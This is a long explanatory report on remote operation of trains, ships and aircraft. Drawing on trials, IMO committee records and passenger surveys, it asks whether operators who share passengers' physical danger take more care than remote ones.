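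Australian freight trains with drivers on board have had similar collisions. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) concerns a driver at Port Hedland whose train ran into the back of a stationary train shortly after 4:30 a.m. The driver had been under stress and waking often during rest periods.

A worse accident happened at Jumperkine on 24 December 2019, when a freight train hit the back of a stationary grain train and the freight train's driver died. Budgen (2024), in *ATSB*, reports that the driver had passed 33 green signals in a row over two hours, then one at caution and one at danger. Emergency braking began only when the grain train came into view. These accidents don't show which kind of train crashes more often, because that comparison would require knowing how far each kind has run. But the Jumperkine driver had every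 reason to stop at the red signal and apparently didn't register it.

### Driving a train from another city

*Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which drivers from the Dutch railway company NS controlled a main-line train by video. From June to September 2025, they made 92 runs from a desk in Utrecht, about 120 kilometres from the train, which ran between Hengelo and Enschede among ordinary traffic at up to 125 km/h. The drivers were all qualified but had never driven remotely before, and the first three runs of each day were for training.

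The remotely driven train had a safety driver on board who could brake at any time. It would also brake automatically if it lost contact with Utrecht for two seconds. This mattered when 17,500 people at a music festival beside the line overloaded the mobile network, making remote driving impossible.

The drivers were generally more cautious than usual. If losing their physical stake had made them reckless, they should have driven faster and braked later. Several did break the speed limit, doing 132 km/h instead of 125, but they slowed down once they noticed or someone told them. They explained that they couldn't feel the forces they normally used to judge speed. The lack of these cues can explain the unnoticed speeding and also the caution, since drivers left a margin where they knew they were judging badly.

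They also found it hard to judge where the train would stop. At one station, the average stopping point was only 0.3 metres from the target, but short stops and overshoots cancel out in that average. Some stops were more than 20 metres off. The cameras didn't cover the area to the front right of the train, and a human-factors expert who watched the runs noted that stop signs disappeared from the picture.

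One driver nearly missed a red signal. The test leader had just complimented the driver on how well the training was going, and the driver later admitted becoming overconfident and trying to drive less defensively. After a station stop, the train passed a yellow signal, which was very unusual on that route, and the driver didn't consciously register it. The next signal was red. The driver hesitated, decided it was yellow and told the staff on the train. By the time the driver realized the mistake, the safety driver was already braking harder, and the train stopped at a safe distance from the signal.

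Braakman and colleagues suspect a combination of tiredness, unfamiliar equipment, expectations from earlier runs and cameras that made red and yellow hard to tell apart. NS has a system that warns drivers who approach a red signal too fast, but it was only in the cab, not at the desk in Utrecht. The driver was visibly upset afterwards, which suggests the mistake didn't come from indifference. A driver at Jumperkine made a similar mistake when, used to green signals, he or she missed a caution and then a red. Unlike the driver in Utrecht, that driver was in danger.

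We can't tell from the trial how remote drivers would behave on their own, because observers watched every run and three colleagues were on the train. Knowing that a safety driver could step in might have made the remote drivers bolder, while fear of hurting a colleague might have made them more careful. The researchers left out emergencies and equipment failures, and runs of about ten minutes were too short to test whether drivers stayed alert. The remote drivers also kept triggering the emergency brakes by mishandling the dead-man's device, which stops the train if the driver doesn't respond. After the first day, the safety driver took over the device as well.

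### What drivers said about danger and responsibility

In *HTO Analysis on Remote Shunting Operations* (Dreßler, Brandenburger and colleagues, 2025), 24 Swiss drivers controlled a locomotive in a Zurich shunting yard from an office elsewhere in the city. One said the feeling of safety was different "because you are not directly affected by an accident". The driver added that a remote driver would still be interested, but not directly involved on site.

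This remark is the clearest statement of the shared-fate argument by any driver in these trials, but it describes only one driver's feeling. The drivers reported going more slowly than they would on the locomotive, some by as much as half, and blamed a lack of precision. Dreßler and colleagues didn't have them repeat the tasks on board, so these comparisons rest on the drivers' own impressions.

Other drivers pointed out that remote work would be safer for them, because walking along the tracks is dangerous. Several worried about what they could no longer check. A common failure was not spotting a brake shoe, a metal wedge on the rail that stops a vehicle from rolling. On site, a driver can check by leaning out of the window or walking around the locomotive. Drivers also asked who would make sure that a vehicle was properly parked and who would go to the scene of an accident.

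Better displays can replace some of what drivers lose when they leave the cab. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (2026), from the same Swiss trial, recommends showing the speed in tenths of a kilometre per hour in the centre of the operator's view, partly to make up for not being able to feel the train.

*Remote train driving from the driver's perspective* (Thorslund, Babel and Rosberg, 2025) describes a Swedish study in which 15 drivers took a small prototype train along 700 metres of track, once from the cab and once remotely. They generally preferred the cab, where they felt more in control and could judge speed and braking better. One asked who would take responsibility for the passengers if the camera feed failed. The same research group had previously found that people drove more cautiously from a distance and felt that it was more demanding and frustrating.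 The 2025 study compared the same people in both places, which rules out differences in skill or temperament. But leaving the cab took away the sensory cues and the danger at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects.

German researchers Adam and Naumann came closer to separating the effect of relying on video from the effect of removing the driver from danger. In *Performance and usability testing of a tablet based train remote control* (2025), drivers stayed on the train but lost their direct view of the track. In *Human Factors evaluation of a tablet-based train remote control* (2025), Naumann and Adam reported that people were less aware of the situation and had a higher mental workload when they could see only video. Video can therefore cause some of the problems of remote driving even when the driver is on board and shares the risk of a crash.

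### What has to happen before such trains can run

American regulators first required anyone who controls a locomotive remotely to be certified wherever an engineer doing the same work would need certification. The Federal Railroad Administration rejected the railroads' first training programmes, which lasted one week, and insisted on at least two weeks. Operators who break the rules can lose their certificates for between 15 days and three years, so they have a personal stake in following the rules even when no accident results.

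The agency was much warier of remote control on main lines. It recommended limiting remote-controlled trains there to 15 mph and 1,000 feet in length, and keeping them off long slopes. It worried that signal delay would interfere with braking, and that a lost connection could cause a derailment by triggering sudden braking, which can break a long freight train apart. Automatic braking is therefore not always safe, especially with heavy trains.

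European Union rules require a railway to assess the risks of any significant change to its technology or operations, and to have an independent body check the assessment. The Dutch trial kept a qualified driver on board throughout. Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) says that running a train without a driver on board would require, among other things, a safe voice link and a way to start the train's systems remotely. In 2024, VTI's *Remote-controlled train tested on Sweden's oldest narrow gauge railway* suggested that remote-controlled trains might be 15 to 20 years away.

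TC-Rail, a French project, worked on remote driving as a step towards autonomous trains. Railway International's *Hybrid communications take train remote driving a step forward* describes how the project's partners, including the national railway SNCF, built a link that switches between two kinds of 4G connection and a satellite. The first uses of remote driving will probably not involve many passengers. Michel and colleagues work on TELLi, another French project, which would use remote drivers to move empty trains between stations and depots and to rescue autonomous trains that have broken down, possibly with passengers inside.

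A rescue like that would leave passengers depending on someone who doesn't share their danger, when the automation has already failed. As an alternative, German researchers Naumann and Dreßler (2025) propose keeping a specially trained attendant on board who could drive the train by tablet during a disruption. The attendant would share the passengers' danger and could also smell smoke, which Michel and colleagues warn that a remote driver might miss.

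### What automatic braking leaves to the operator

Automatic protection makes careless driving less dangerous. Suppose drivers in the cab fail to brake for 10 in every million red signals, and remote drivers, being slightly less careful, fail to brake for 15. Without protection, remote driving would add five overruns per million red signals. If automatic brakes caught 99% of the failures, it would add only one overrun per 20 million. Remote drivers would still be less careful, but this would be hard to detect from accident statistics.

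A good safety record on a protected line is therefore weak evidence that remote operators are as careful as drivers on board. A better measure would be how often the automatic brakes or a safety driver must intervene, compared with the figure for drivers in the cab. The Dutch trial recorded these interventions but had no comparison group of drivers in the cab.

Drivers in the trials showed little sign of taking more risks because they were out of danger. They mostly slowed down, and their worst mistakes involved things they couldn't see, feel or tell apart. But these were trained drivers under observation, and someone who has done the job alone for five years might behave differently. On a line with reliable automatic protection, even a decline in care might cause few deaths. It would matter more in a yard or at a construction site, where no system stops the train for a person on the track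 or a forgotten brake shoe.

Someone also has to keep the protection working. In one American yard, a remote-controlled locomotive had a system that was supposed to stop it before the end of the track. When the locomotive came back from the repair shop, nobody tested the system before putting the locomotive to work. The system failed, and the locomotive ran off the end of the track into a dirt bank. The Federal Railroad Administration then recommended strict checks and a backup, because employees were "totally dependent" on the system to stop the train. Removing the engineer from the cab had not changed the safety of the people who skipped the test.

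## Why must a ship's master be on board when other people are?

In the Dutch railway trial, a qualified driver stayed on the train in case the remote driver made a mistake. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, allows the master of a cargo ship to command it from land. But if crew or other people are on board, the master should be there in person, for "the safety of personnel and operations".

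The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 under resolution MSC.595(111) of IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. It covers cargo ships with functions that software or people on land can run, if the country that registers the ship finds existing rules unworkable or insufficient. It excludes passenger ships, so it doesn't determine who should command a remotely run ferry. But cargo ships can carry technicians, scientists and a few paying passengers, because the main safety convention counts a ship as a passenger ship only if it carries more than twelve passengers.

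Governments don't have to apply the Code, and its clauses are worded with "should" where a binding treaty would use "shall". So the Code alone does not yet require a master on board, although other shipping law still applies.

Every ship under the Code should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, however much of the work software does. The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, from which people can run some or all of the ship's functions. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. Anyone who takes over command at a centre should first have enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship.

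### How the rule came about

In September 2022, a joint working group from three IMO committees discussed the responsibilities of masters and crews on such ships. According to Elsayed, the Nautical Institute then used the safety committee's 106th session to raise the danger to people on ships without a master. Elsayed argued that masters' concern for their own lives prevents accidents.

The joint group did not at first require every master to be on board. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) says that in April 2023 the group agreed that there should always be a human master with the means to intervene, but that whether the master needed to be on board would depend on the ship's technology and on whether it carried people.

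When the group met again in May 2024, delegations disagreed about ships with people on board. One delegation argued that a master's overriding authority doesn't depend on technology, and that IMO's existing safety management rules imply that the master is on board. Others worried about what would happen if the master was on land and the connection failed. Someone on board with a master's qualifications might take over until the connection returned, but some delegations thought qualifications alone wouldn't be enough.

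The view closest to opposition in the report is that a master could continue to command from land if there were backup plans and a good enough connection. The report doesn't say which countries held this view. The group agreed that a master could delegate tasks but not overall responsibility, and it left the safety committee to decide whether the master must be on board.

By early 2025, the draft Code contained the rule in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators haven't agreed on. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft paper that Germany circulated to other EU governments, proposed removing the brackets. Its co-sponsors were the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the Nautical Institute, and international federations of shipmasters' associations and transport workers' unions.

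In June 2025, the committee made what Nautilus International (2025), a union for maritime professionals, called a "firm decision" that the master must be on board whenever anyone else is. The union said it had argued strongly for this throughout. The Nautical Institute's *IMO's Maritime Safety Committee* (2025) lists Elsayed among the institute's representatives at that session. It focuses on another precaution, a proposal with Mexico and Nigeria to limit the risks of trials that replace the second lookout at night with technology.

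### A personal stake or a competent person on the spot?

The phrase "the safety of personnel and operations" could refer to two reasons for having the master on board. Masters who share the danger might take more care. Masters on board can also smell smoke, lead the firefighting and give orders when the connection fails, which would be useful even if they were no more careful than a master on land.

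The committee papers support the second reason. The delegations worried about lost connections and unclear authority. None of the views IMO recorded in May 2024 mentions masters' concern for their own lives, and neither does Germany's draft when it explains its clauses on the master.

An earlier draft of the Code came closer to the idea of shared fate. It would have given the people in danger, the crew on board, overriding authority over remote operators on the safety of people and operations. In the paper circulated by the Council of the EU, the co-sponsors objected to settling authority by location. They proposed instead that remote operators shouldn't confirm the safety of jobs that have to be done on board, such as work or a rescue in an enclosed space. This limit concerns what a person can check, regardless of their own risk, since somebody at the hatch can test whether the air in a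 ship's tank is deadly.

Elsayed cites the master's self-preservation, but he also argues that a ship in the open sea needs a competent person on board because it can't get immediate help. He would consider exemptions near the coast, for example around wind farms, if the operators had clearly quantified the risks and rescuers were close by. But a master on land is equally safe whether the ship is near the coast or far out at sea, so his exemption makes sense only if competent help matters more than the master's fear for their own safety.

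He also argues that technology can't easily show empathy in a crisis. That may be a good reason not to leave frightened people alone with software, but a human master on land could talk to them by radio.

Nautilus says it wanted to protect seafarers and the rules for existing ships. As a union for ships' officers, it may also have supported the rule to keep officers' jobs at sea, though that wouldn't make its safety argument wrong.

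The two reasons would lead to different rules:

| Question | To give the master a personal stake | To have a competent person on the spot | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a very reliable connection and backup replace a master on board? | No | Largely | Makes no exception |
| Should the person steering be on board? | Yes | Not if someone on board can take over | Remote operators may keep watch |
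| Should a master sail on an otherwise empty ship? | Perhaps, to protect other ships | Only if nobody can run the ship safely from land | The master may stay on land |

The rule is stricter than competence alone would require, because it applies however good the connection is. That may simply be caution about a new technology. The rule is also a weak way to create a personal stake, because remote operators may keep watch while people are on board. Someone safe on land could decide whether to turn away from another ship while the master, who might drown in a collision, is asleep in a cabin.

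Sending a master to sea also puts one more person in danger. Suppose everyone on board has the same chance of dying in an accident, and the master's presence reduces that chance. If there are ten technicians on board, the master is the eleventh person at risk and has to reduce the risk by more than one-eleventh, or about 9%, to save lives on average. With one technician, the reduction has to be more than half. If the ship is otherwise empty, the master can't save any lives on board, although people on other ships might benefit. This is a good reason to apply the rule only when other people are on board, whether masters protect them through fear or through skill.

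### Why a Dutch study kept someone in the wheelhouse

In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) studied vessels on rivers and canals for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government's waterways agency. They listed what an operator does in the wheelhouse, then asked what could go wrong if someone on land did it instead. They also watched remote navigation in the port of Rotterdam twice, once from the vessel and once from the control centre.

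Schipper and Hijdra identified 11 areas of risk, including voyage planning, watching traffic, fire alarms and the transfer of control between vessel and land. A complete loss of the data connection was a critical concern. They concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time, unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position or course.

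This is stricter than the MASS Code, which requires only that the master be somewhere on board. The stricter rule makes sense on a river, because a barge travelling at 15 km/h covers 250 metres in a minute and could hit a bridge or the bank before someone in a cabin reached the controls. A ship in the open sea usually has more time.

The study supports having a competent person on the spot, but doesn't test whether personal danger matters. Schipper and Hijdra assumed that operators in both places were fit, rested and free of conflicting goals, so their analysis leaves out a remote operator who is tempted to skip a tedious check. They did not compare accident rates either, and only one company was running remote operations on Dutch inland waters.

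Their conditions suggest that they cared about skill and time to react. The operator could leave the wheelhouse once a fallback had proved reliable, although a reliable fallback would not restore a remote operator's personal stake. They also recommended research into a qualification for crew who support remote operations, below that of boatmaster (the person in charge of an inland vessel). But they assumed from the start that a boatmaster on board would remain responsible as long as there were any crew, so the study isn't independent evidence for that arrangement.

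### What the Code asks when nobody is on board

A master on land can command a ship with nobody on board, but IMO tries to ensure that the people and equipment at the remote operations centre are good enough. Remote operators should have at least the qualifications required by the international convention on seafarers' training, plus training in remote operation. They should know the particular ship and practise for emergencies. IMO also sensibly advises designing watchkeeping duties to keep operators attentive, but doesn't explain how.

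Governments may count experience at a remote operations centre as time at sea when they renew someone's certificate. A master could therefore stay qualified for years without going to sea. This may be fair if commanding from land exercises the same skills, but the lack of recent time at sea could matter if the master later had to command a ship with people on board.

Operators should be able to override the navigation software immediately, using simple controls that don't depend on the software. An override from land needs a working connection, so the connection should survive any single failure. If the connection fails anyway, the ship should enter a "fallback state", a planned response that keeps it from harming people, other ships or the environment. For example, it might drop anchor, which the Code says should be possible remotely or automatically in that state.

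Ships should also keep records for at least 30 days, with enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what the software and the remote operators did. These records can't save a ship already in danger, but they make it easier to learn from near misses. A master who knows that investigators can review every decision also has another reason to be careful.

### Rescue by an empty ship

Masters have a duty to help people in danger at sea, which is much harder to do without a crew. In *IMO Maritime Safety Committee convenes for 110th session at IMO headquarters*, the International Maritime Rescue Federation expressed concern that some governments might treat crewless ships as unable to rescue people. The federation thinks every ship must be able to do so. Marine Link (2025) reported that the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee had decided that crewless ships should be able to help and would need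 a plan for doing so.

Under the adopted text, each ship should have its own plan, and rescue equipment that people can use safely without a crew. Survivors should have somewhere safe to stay and a way to talk to a remote operations centre.

Rescuing people at sea creates an exception that the rule on the master's presence doesn't mention. Once survivors climb onto a crewless ship, it has people on board but no master. Under a literal reading of the Code, the master should be there too, but nobody could arrange that in the middle of a rescue. IMO therefore accepts that, at least for a while, people may be on a ship whose master is on land.

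A rescue could sometimes be easier if the master didn't share the danger. The law of the sea excuses masters from a rescue that would seriously endanger their own ship, crew or passengers. A master on land could send an empty ship into waves that would be too dangerous for a crew. But the ship would have to get exhausted people out of the water with nobody on deck to help them.

### Responsibility without the means to act

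A rule can name a master without giving that person the information, time or authority to do the job. The legal scholar Leite Neves da Luz (2026) calls this a "capability gap" in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. He distinguishes it from the more familiar worry that nobody will be responsible for what an autonomous ship does. The Code makes the master responsible for safe operation, although it doesn't decide who would be legally liable for an accident.

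Suppose a ship's software keeps it on course towards a fishing boat. The master on land sees only a message that no action is needed, so has no reason to intervene. If the screen instead shows a warning 20 seconds before the collision, but taking control takes 30 seconds, the master can't prevent it. Or the master might have plenty of time but need a manager's approval to change course. In each case, blaming the responsible person afterwards would be pointless, even though they would be easy to identify.

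Leite Neves da Luz thinks real control therefore requires understandable information, enough time to act, clear lines of authority, and records that show afterwards whether the master could have intervened. He finds support for all of this in the Code. He doesn't think a master needs to be able to reconstruct every step of the software's calculations, as long as they can judge whether its output is reliable in the circumstances.

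His argument also shows a limit to the value of personal danger. In Shavell's model, people take care because it makes an accident less likely. If masters can't influence what the ship does, whether they are on board or on land, extra care achieves nothing, however much they stand to lose. Under the Code, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time. This prevents conflicting commands, but a master on board may have to take control back from land before acting. Schipper and Hijdra included a failed transfer of control among their 11 risks.

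However, Leite Neves da Luz bases his argument on the text of the Code and the law of the sea, so we can't use it to estimate how often such gaps occur. It also doesn't show that personal danger is irrelevant when masters do have control. Two masters with the same information and the same override could still differ in how hard they look for signs of danger. El Faro's master had full authority to change course and his own life was at risk, but he didn't use the latest forecast.

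### One master, several ships

A company could save money by putting one master in charge of several empty ships. The joint working group supported the idea in principle in 2023 but wanted a detailed discussion of when it would be acceptable. According to Germany's draft of March 2025, that discussion had not taken place. The Council of the EU paper recommended finishing the Code first and exploring the idea during a later trial period, partly because sharing a master affects what the master should do in an emergency. Nautilus reported in June 2025 that the committee had deferred the question.

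The rule on the master's presence already prevents companies from assigning one master to two ships at the same time if both have people on board, because the master can't be on both.

The difficulty with empty ships is that one master may face several emergencies at once. Suppose one master commands ten ships, and each has a 1% chance on any day of needing the master's full attention. If the problems are unrelated, two or more ships will need it on about 0.4% of days, or roughly three times every two years, and the master will have to decide which ship to neglect. Ships caught in the same storm, or running the same faulty software, would get into trouble together much more often.

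IMO prepared for centres that operate several ships, though this is different from one master commanding them all. Each ship should have its own document setting out the minimum staff, and every government that issues such a document should approve the centre's overall plan for watchkeeping. Alerts should show which ship they concern, and operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, its approval may need to be reviewed.

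### The path to binding rules

IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a timetable for making the Code mandatory. The safety committee planned to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to design an "experience-building phase", during which governments will try the voluntary version. Work on the mandatory version should start in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

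Counting safe voyages won't be enough to show that the Code works. Even if crewless ships completed 300 voyages without a serious accident, the true accident rate could plausibly be as high as one in 100 voyages. Leite Neves da Luz would rather test what happens when connections deteriorate, several ships raise alerts at once, or a master tries to override the software under time pressure. He also suggests studying near misses and failed interventions, which could show when a master has formal command but no real control.

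These tests would measure masters' ability to act much better than their willingness to be careful. To measure willingness, governments could compare how masters on board and masters on land respond to the same forecast, including how often they delay sailing or take a longer route. The comparison would have to cover many routine decisions and account for the fact that it can be reasonable to take more risk with a ship that, like a drone, has no one on board.

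## Do passengers want a pilot who shares their fate?

Governments agreed at the IMO that a ship's master should be on board when other people are. Air passengers can press for something similar by refusing to fly without a pilot, and many say they would. In April and May 2017, the Swiss bank UBS asked 7,940 people in five countries how likely they were to take a pilotless flight. Vance, Bird and Tiffin report in *Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?* (2019) that 54% said unlikely and 17% said likely. Half said they wouldn't buy a ticket even if it was cheaper.

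News reports made this result sound firmer and more specific than it was. Nusca (2017), *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly*, had a headline about fully automated aircraft, but its text said that 54% refused to board a "remote-controlled plane". "Pilotless" could mean either, so we don't know which people had in mind.

Other surveys have produced very different figures. The Air Line Pilots Association, an American union, commissioned one in 2018. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) describes another by Ansys, which sells engineering software to developers of autonomous vehicles. The most recent is *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft*, a Kingston University London study published in December 2025.

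| Survey | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2017 | 7,940 in five countries | Taking a pilotless flight | 17% likely |
| Air Line Pilots Association, 2018 | 1,109 Americans | Removing pilots from the cockpit | 81% opposed |
| Ansys, 2019 | 22,041 in 11 markets | Flying in an autonomous aircraft within ten years | 58% willing |
| Ansys, 2019 | The same people | Doing so within their lifetime | 70% willing |
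| Kingston, 2025 | 312 passengers | Boarding a pilotless aircraft | 23% willing |
| Kingston, 2025 | The same people | Boarding one with a better safety record than human-flown aircraft | 78% likely |

The union and the software company Ansys each got survey results that suited their interests. The union asked about removing pilots, while Ansys let people imagine the technology after years of development. Ansys also surveyed people in China and India, which UBS did not.

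Age doesn't explain the low figure from Kingston. More than 80% of the 18- to 24-year-olds in the Ansys survey were willing to fly without a pilot, compared with 45% of people aged 65 or older. The Kingston researchers recruited through social media, and 93% of their respondents were between 18 and 34, so we would expect them to be more willing than average to fly without a pilot.

The two Kingston questions offer the most useful comparison because the same people answered both. Their willingness to fly without a pilot rose from 23% to 78% when the aircraft had a better safety record. Most respondents therefore didn't insist on a pilot who shared their danger. They may want one mainly because they have no other evidence that the flight is safe. But it is easy to accept a hypothetical safety record in a questionnaire, and people might be harder to convince before a real flight.

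Vance and colleagues draw a rising curve of willingness to fly without a pilot through six surveys from 2003 to 2018. In the first two, only about one person in ten was willing. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so it's unclear how much opinion changed.

### Moving the pilot to the ground

A fully automated flight has no human pilot, so people who reject it may object to losing the pilot's skill, personal stake or both. Comparing a pilot in the cockpit with one on the ground is more informative.

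Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, asked 104 Americans and 97 Indians to imagine a flight between two major cities with a pilot in the cockpit, a pilot at a ground station, or an autopilot that worked without human involvement. Participants rated their comfort, trust and willingness to fly on a scale from −3 to +3. Both nationalities rated the cockpit pilot positively and the other two negatively, though the Americans gave stronger ratings in both directions. The ground pilot and the autopilot received almost the same ratings.

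If participants had mainly wanted human judgment, they should have preferred the ground pilot to the autopilot. Shared fate could explain why they didn't, since a ground pilot wouldn't die in a crash either. But a ground pilot also depends on a radio link that could fail or be hijacked, and may react more slowly than a pilot on board. Participants could reasonably have thought these problems made a ground pilot no better than an autopilot. The researchers also gave drones as an example of remote control, which may have brought military strikes to mind.

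People's preferences are clearer when somebody stays on board. In *Perceptions of Cockpit Configurations* (2017), Mehta, Rice and colleagues found that Americans and Indians were least willing to fly with an autopilot alone. Rice and Winter (2015) found that passengers liked the usual two pilots best, followed by one pilot with ground support, and then no pilot.

Tam's 2011 survey of aircraft traders and university staff found an even larger difference. Vance and colleagues, who read the figures off bar charts, report that 13% supported an airliner under automatic or ground control, while 78% supported an automated one with a backup pilot on board. The backup pilot would share the passengers' danger, but could also take over if the automation failed.

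### Five kinds of air taxi

NASA researchers tested more arrangements. Chancey and Politowicz (2020), in *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, randomly assigned 200 American adults to read one of five descriptions of an air taxi service. Participants then rated their trust in the pilot or operator, how risky the service seemed and whether they intended to use it. These are the average scores out of 100:

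| Who is in charge | Trust in that person | Perceived risk | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board | 67.7 | 44.6 | 55.6 |
| Remote pilot, entirely responsible for one aircraft | 57.4 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| Remote pilot of one aircraft, with help from automation | 61.5 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Remote operator who monitors many aircraft and can take over | 60.6 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Automation, with a remote manager who sends it updates | 62.1 | 53.8 | 48.7 |

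People were about as willing to use the service with a remote pilot helped by automation as with a pilot on board. If they mainly wanted a pilot who shared their danger, they should have been less willing to use it under all four remote arrangements. Fear of a lost connection fits this result better, because automation on the aircraft might keep it flying until the connection returned.

Neither explanation is well supported, because each group had only about 40 people. Intention to use was 10 points higher for the remote pilot with automation than for the one without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

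Chancey and Politowicz also estimated that people's lower trust in a remote pilot who was entirely responsible, compared with a pilot on board, reduced their intention to use the service by about 13 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 24). When they broke trust down, the reliable effects came from doubts about how and why the pilot was doing the job, not how well. Doubts about why are the closest to shared fate, since people may suspect that a pilot who is safe on the ground cares less about them. But they may equally suspect that the company put the pilot there to save money.

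*Political Consumerism & Remote-Piloted Passenger Aircraft*, a University of Oklahoma dissertation, describes an experiment in which some American consumers read about what remotely piloted aircraft can do. They were more willing to fly on one than people who read about other aviation topics or read nothing. The information gave the pilot nothing more to lose, so some of the reluctance to fly is probably about what the technology can do, though readers may also have given the answer they thought was expected.

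### What people worry about

Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, held four focus groups in Britain, with 18 participants in total, about airliners with only one pilot. Every group brought up the Germanwings crash. Participants also worried that a lone pilot might have a heart attack, get tired or make a mistake that nobody else would catch.

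Some participants felt better about a single pilot if someone on the ground could take control. Others asked what would happen if the connection failed or someone hacked the autopilot. One said that "Wi-Fi fails all the time". These participants mostly wanted a backup but disagreed about whether it had to be on the aircraft.

In the survey that followed, 45.9% of respondents were willing to take a short flight with a single pilot, and another 5.5% might have been. So for nearly half, one pilot who would share their fate wasn't enough. The 117 people who answered weren't a representative sample of British passengers.

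Stewart and Harris sorted the focus groups' comments into eight themes, and the pilot's fear of death wasn't one of them. But they asked about flights with one pilot or two, always on board, so participants had little reason to bring it up. Joslin thinks the public may not recognize or fully understand shared fate, in which case some people might care about it without being able to say so.

None of these studies asked passengers directly whether it matters to them that the pilot could die. Overby, a master's student at Eastern Michigan University, did write a questionnaire with two statements on the subject. One was about taking comfort in having pilots on board "because their personal safety depends on their performance", and the other was about worrying that ground pilots might not go to the same extremes to save an aircraft. Overby planned to survey about 50 people but doesn't appear to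 have published any results.

Agreement with those statements wouldn't show how much the pilot's danger matters to people, because the statements themselves suggest the idea. A better survey could ask one group about a pilot who flies by video from a sealed compartment on board, and another group about a pilot who uses the same equipment on the ground. Both descriptions would include the same delay and risk of losing the picture. If people still preferred the pilot in the compartment, shared fate would be a likely reason, although some might hope the pilot would help them escape after a crash.

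Without that kind of evidence, people can interpret the surveys as they like. BALPA, the British pilots' union, cited the UBS results and argued that when something goes wrong, passengers want to know that the pilot is "right there with them". This may well be true, but UBS's figures don't show it, and BALPA has an interest in protecting its members' jobs.

### What pilots think

Most pilots in these surveys want people to stay in the cockpit, and pilots know more than passengers about what happens there. Of the 15 pilots in the Kingston study, 14 agreed that automation had made flying safer, but 12 (80%) opposed removing pilots from the cockpit. Only one thought a pilotless aircraft could match human decisions in an emergency. Another wrote that taking the pilot away "removes the conscience of the flight". This may refer to shared fate, but the meaning is unclear because a pilot on the ground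 would also have a conscience.

The 80% is very imprecise because it comes from only 15 pilots. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random, which they didn't, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

About 70% of them also saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to pilots' jobs, which could have influenced their answers. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, a survey of current, former and future commercial pilots, gives some reason to doubt that it did. Respondents strongly rejected single-pilot airliners, but those who felt less secure in their jobs weren't significantly more opposed.

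Vempati, Woods and Winter (2022), in *Pilots’ willingness to operate in urban air mobility integrated airspace*, surveyed 380 American pilots about flying near highly automated air taxis that carried passengers. According to AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, professional pilots were more willing to fly near an air taxi that had a pilot on board than one that someone monitored remotely.

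The respondents here are pilots the air taxi could hit, not its passengers. A collision could kill both pilots, so the one in the air taxi has the same reason to avoid it as the other pilot. The air taxi's pilot can also look out of the window. In their comments, pilots gave a third reason, doubt that remote pilots had enough training and experience.

*Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace* (Ozyurek, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Ozyurek asked 52 student pilots to imagine flying a small Cessna in clear weather while drones operated in separate airspace. Their willingness to fly didn't differ significantly between remotely piloted and autonomous drones (p = 0.33).

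But Ozyurek compared drones flown by a person on the ground with drones flown by software. Neither kind had anyone on board, so neither had a pilot who could die in a collision. Vempati and colleagues compared a pilot who could die with a remote monitor who couldn't. The two results are compatible, and only Vempati and colleagues' result is relevant to shared fate.

Ozyurek's result is also weak evidence that pilots don't care who or what controls a drone. All the students read about the remotely piloted drones first, and they had little to fear from either kind because the drones were kept in separate airspace. Ozyurek calls his findings inconclusive and says he had far too few participants to compare pilots with different qualifications. The comparison between the two kinds of drone was somewhat stronger because every student rated both, but it could reliably detect only differences of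 about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

Pilots don't always prefer a human at the controls. In *Pilot’s Willingness to Operate in Unmanned Aircraft System Integrated Airspace*, Vempati (2020) found that pilots were most positive about fully autonomous drones that stayed in separate airspace. Their main concern was the airspace, which suggests they would rather keep well away from a drone than have a human fly it.

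### Pilotless flight in late 2026

In 2017, Werfelman reported in *Automatons in the Sky?* on a forecast that remotely piloted aircraft could be technically able to carry passengers as early as 2025. The forecast was roughly right for very small aircraft, since EHang's sightseeing flights were on sale in China by 2026. But Wisk was still waiting for US approval, and no airline was flying passengers without a pilot.

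European regulators have been considering a much smaller change: letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research concluding that there wasn't enough evidence that this would be as safe, with current cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included tiredness, sudden illness and the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes. A pilot flying alone would still share the passengers' danger, so these concerns are all about losing the backup.

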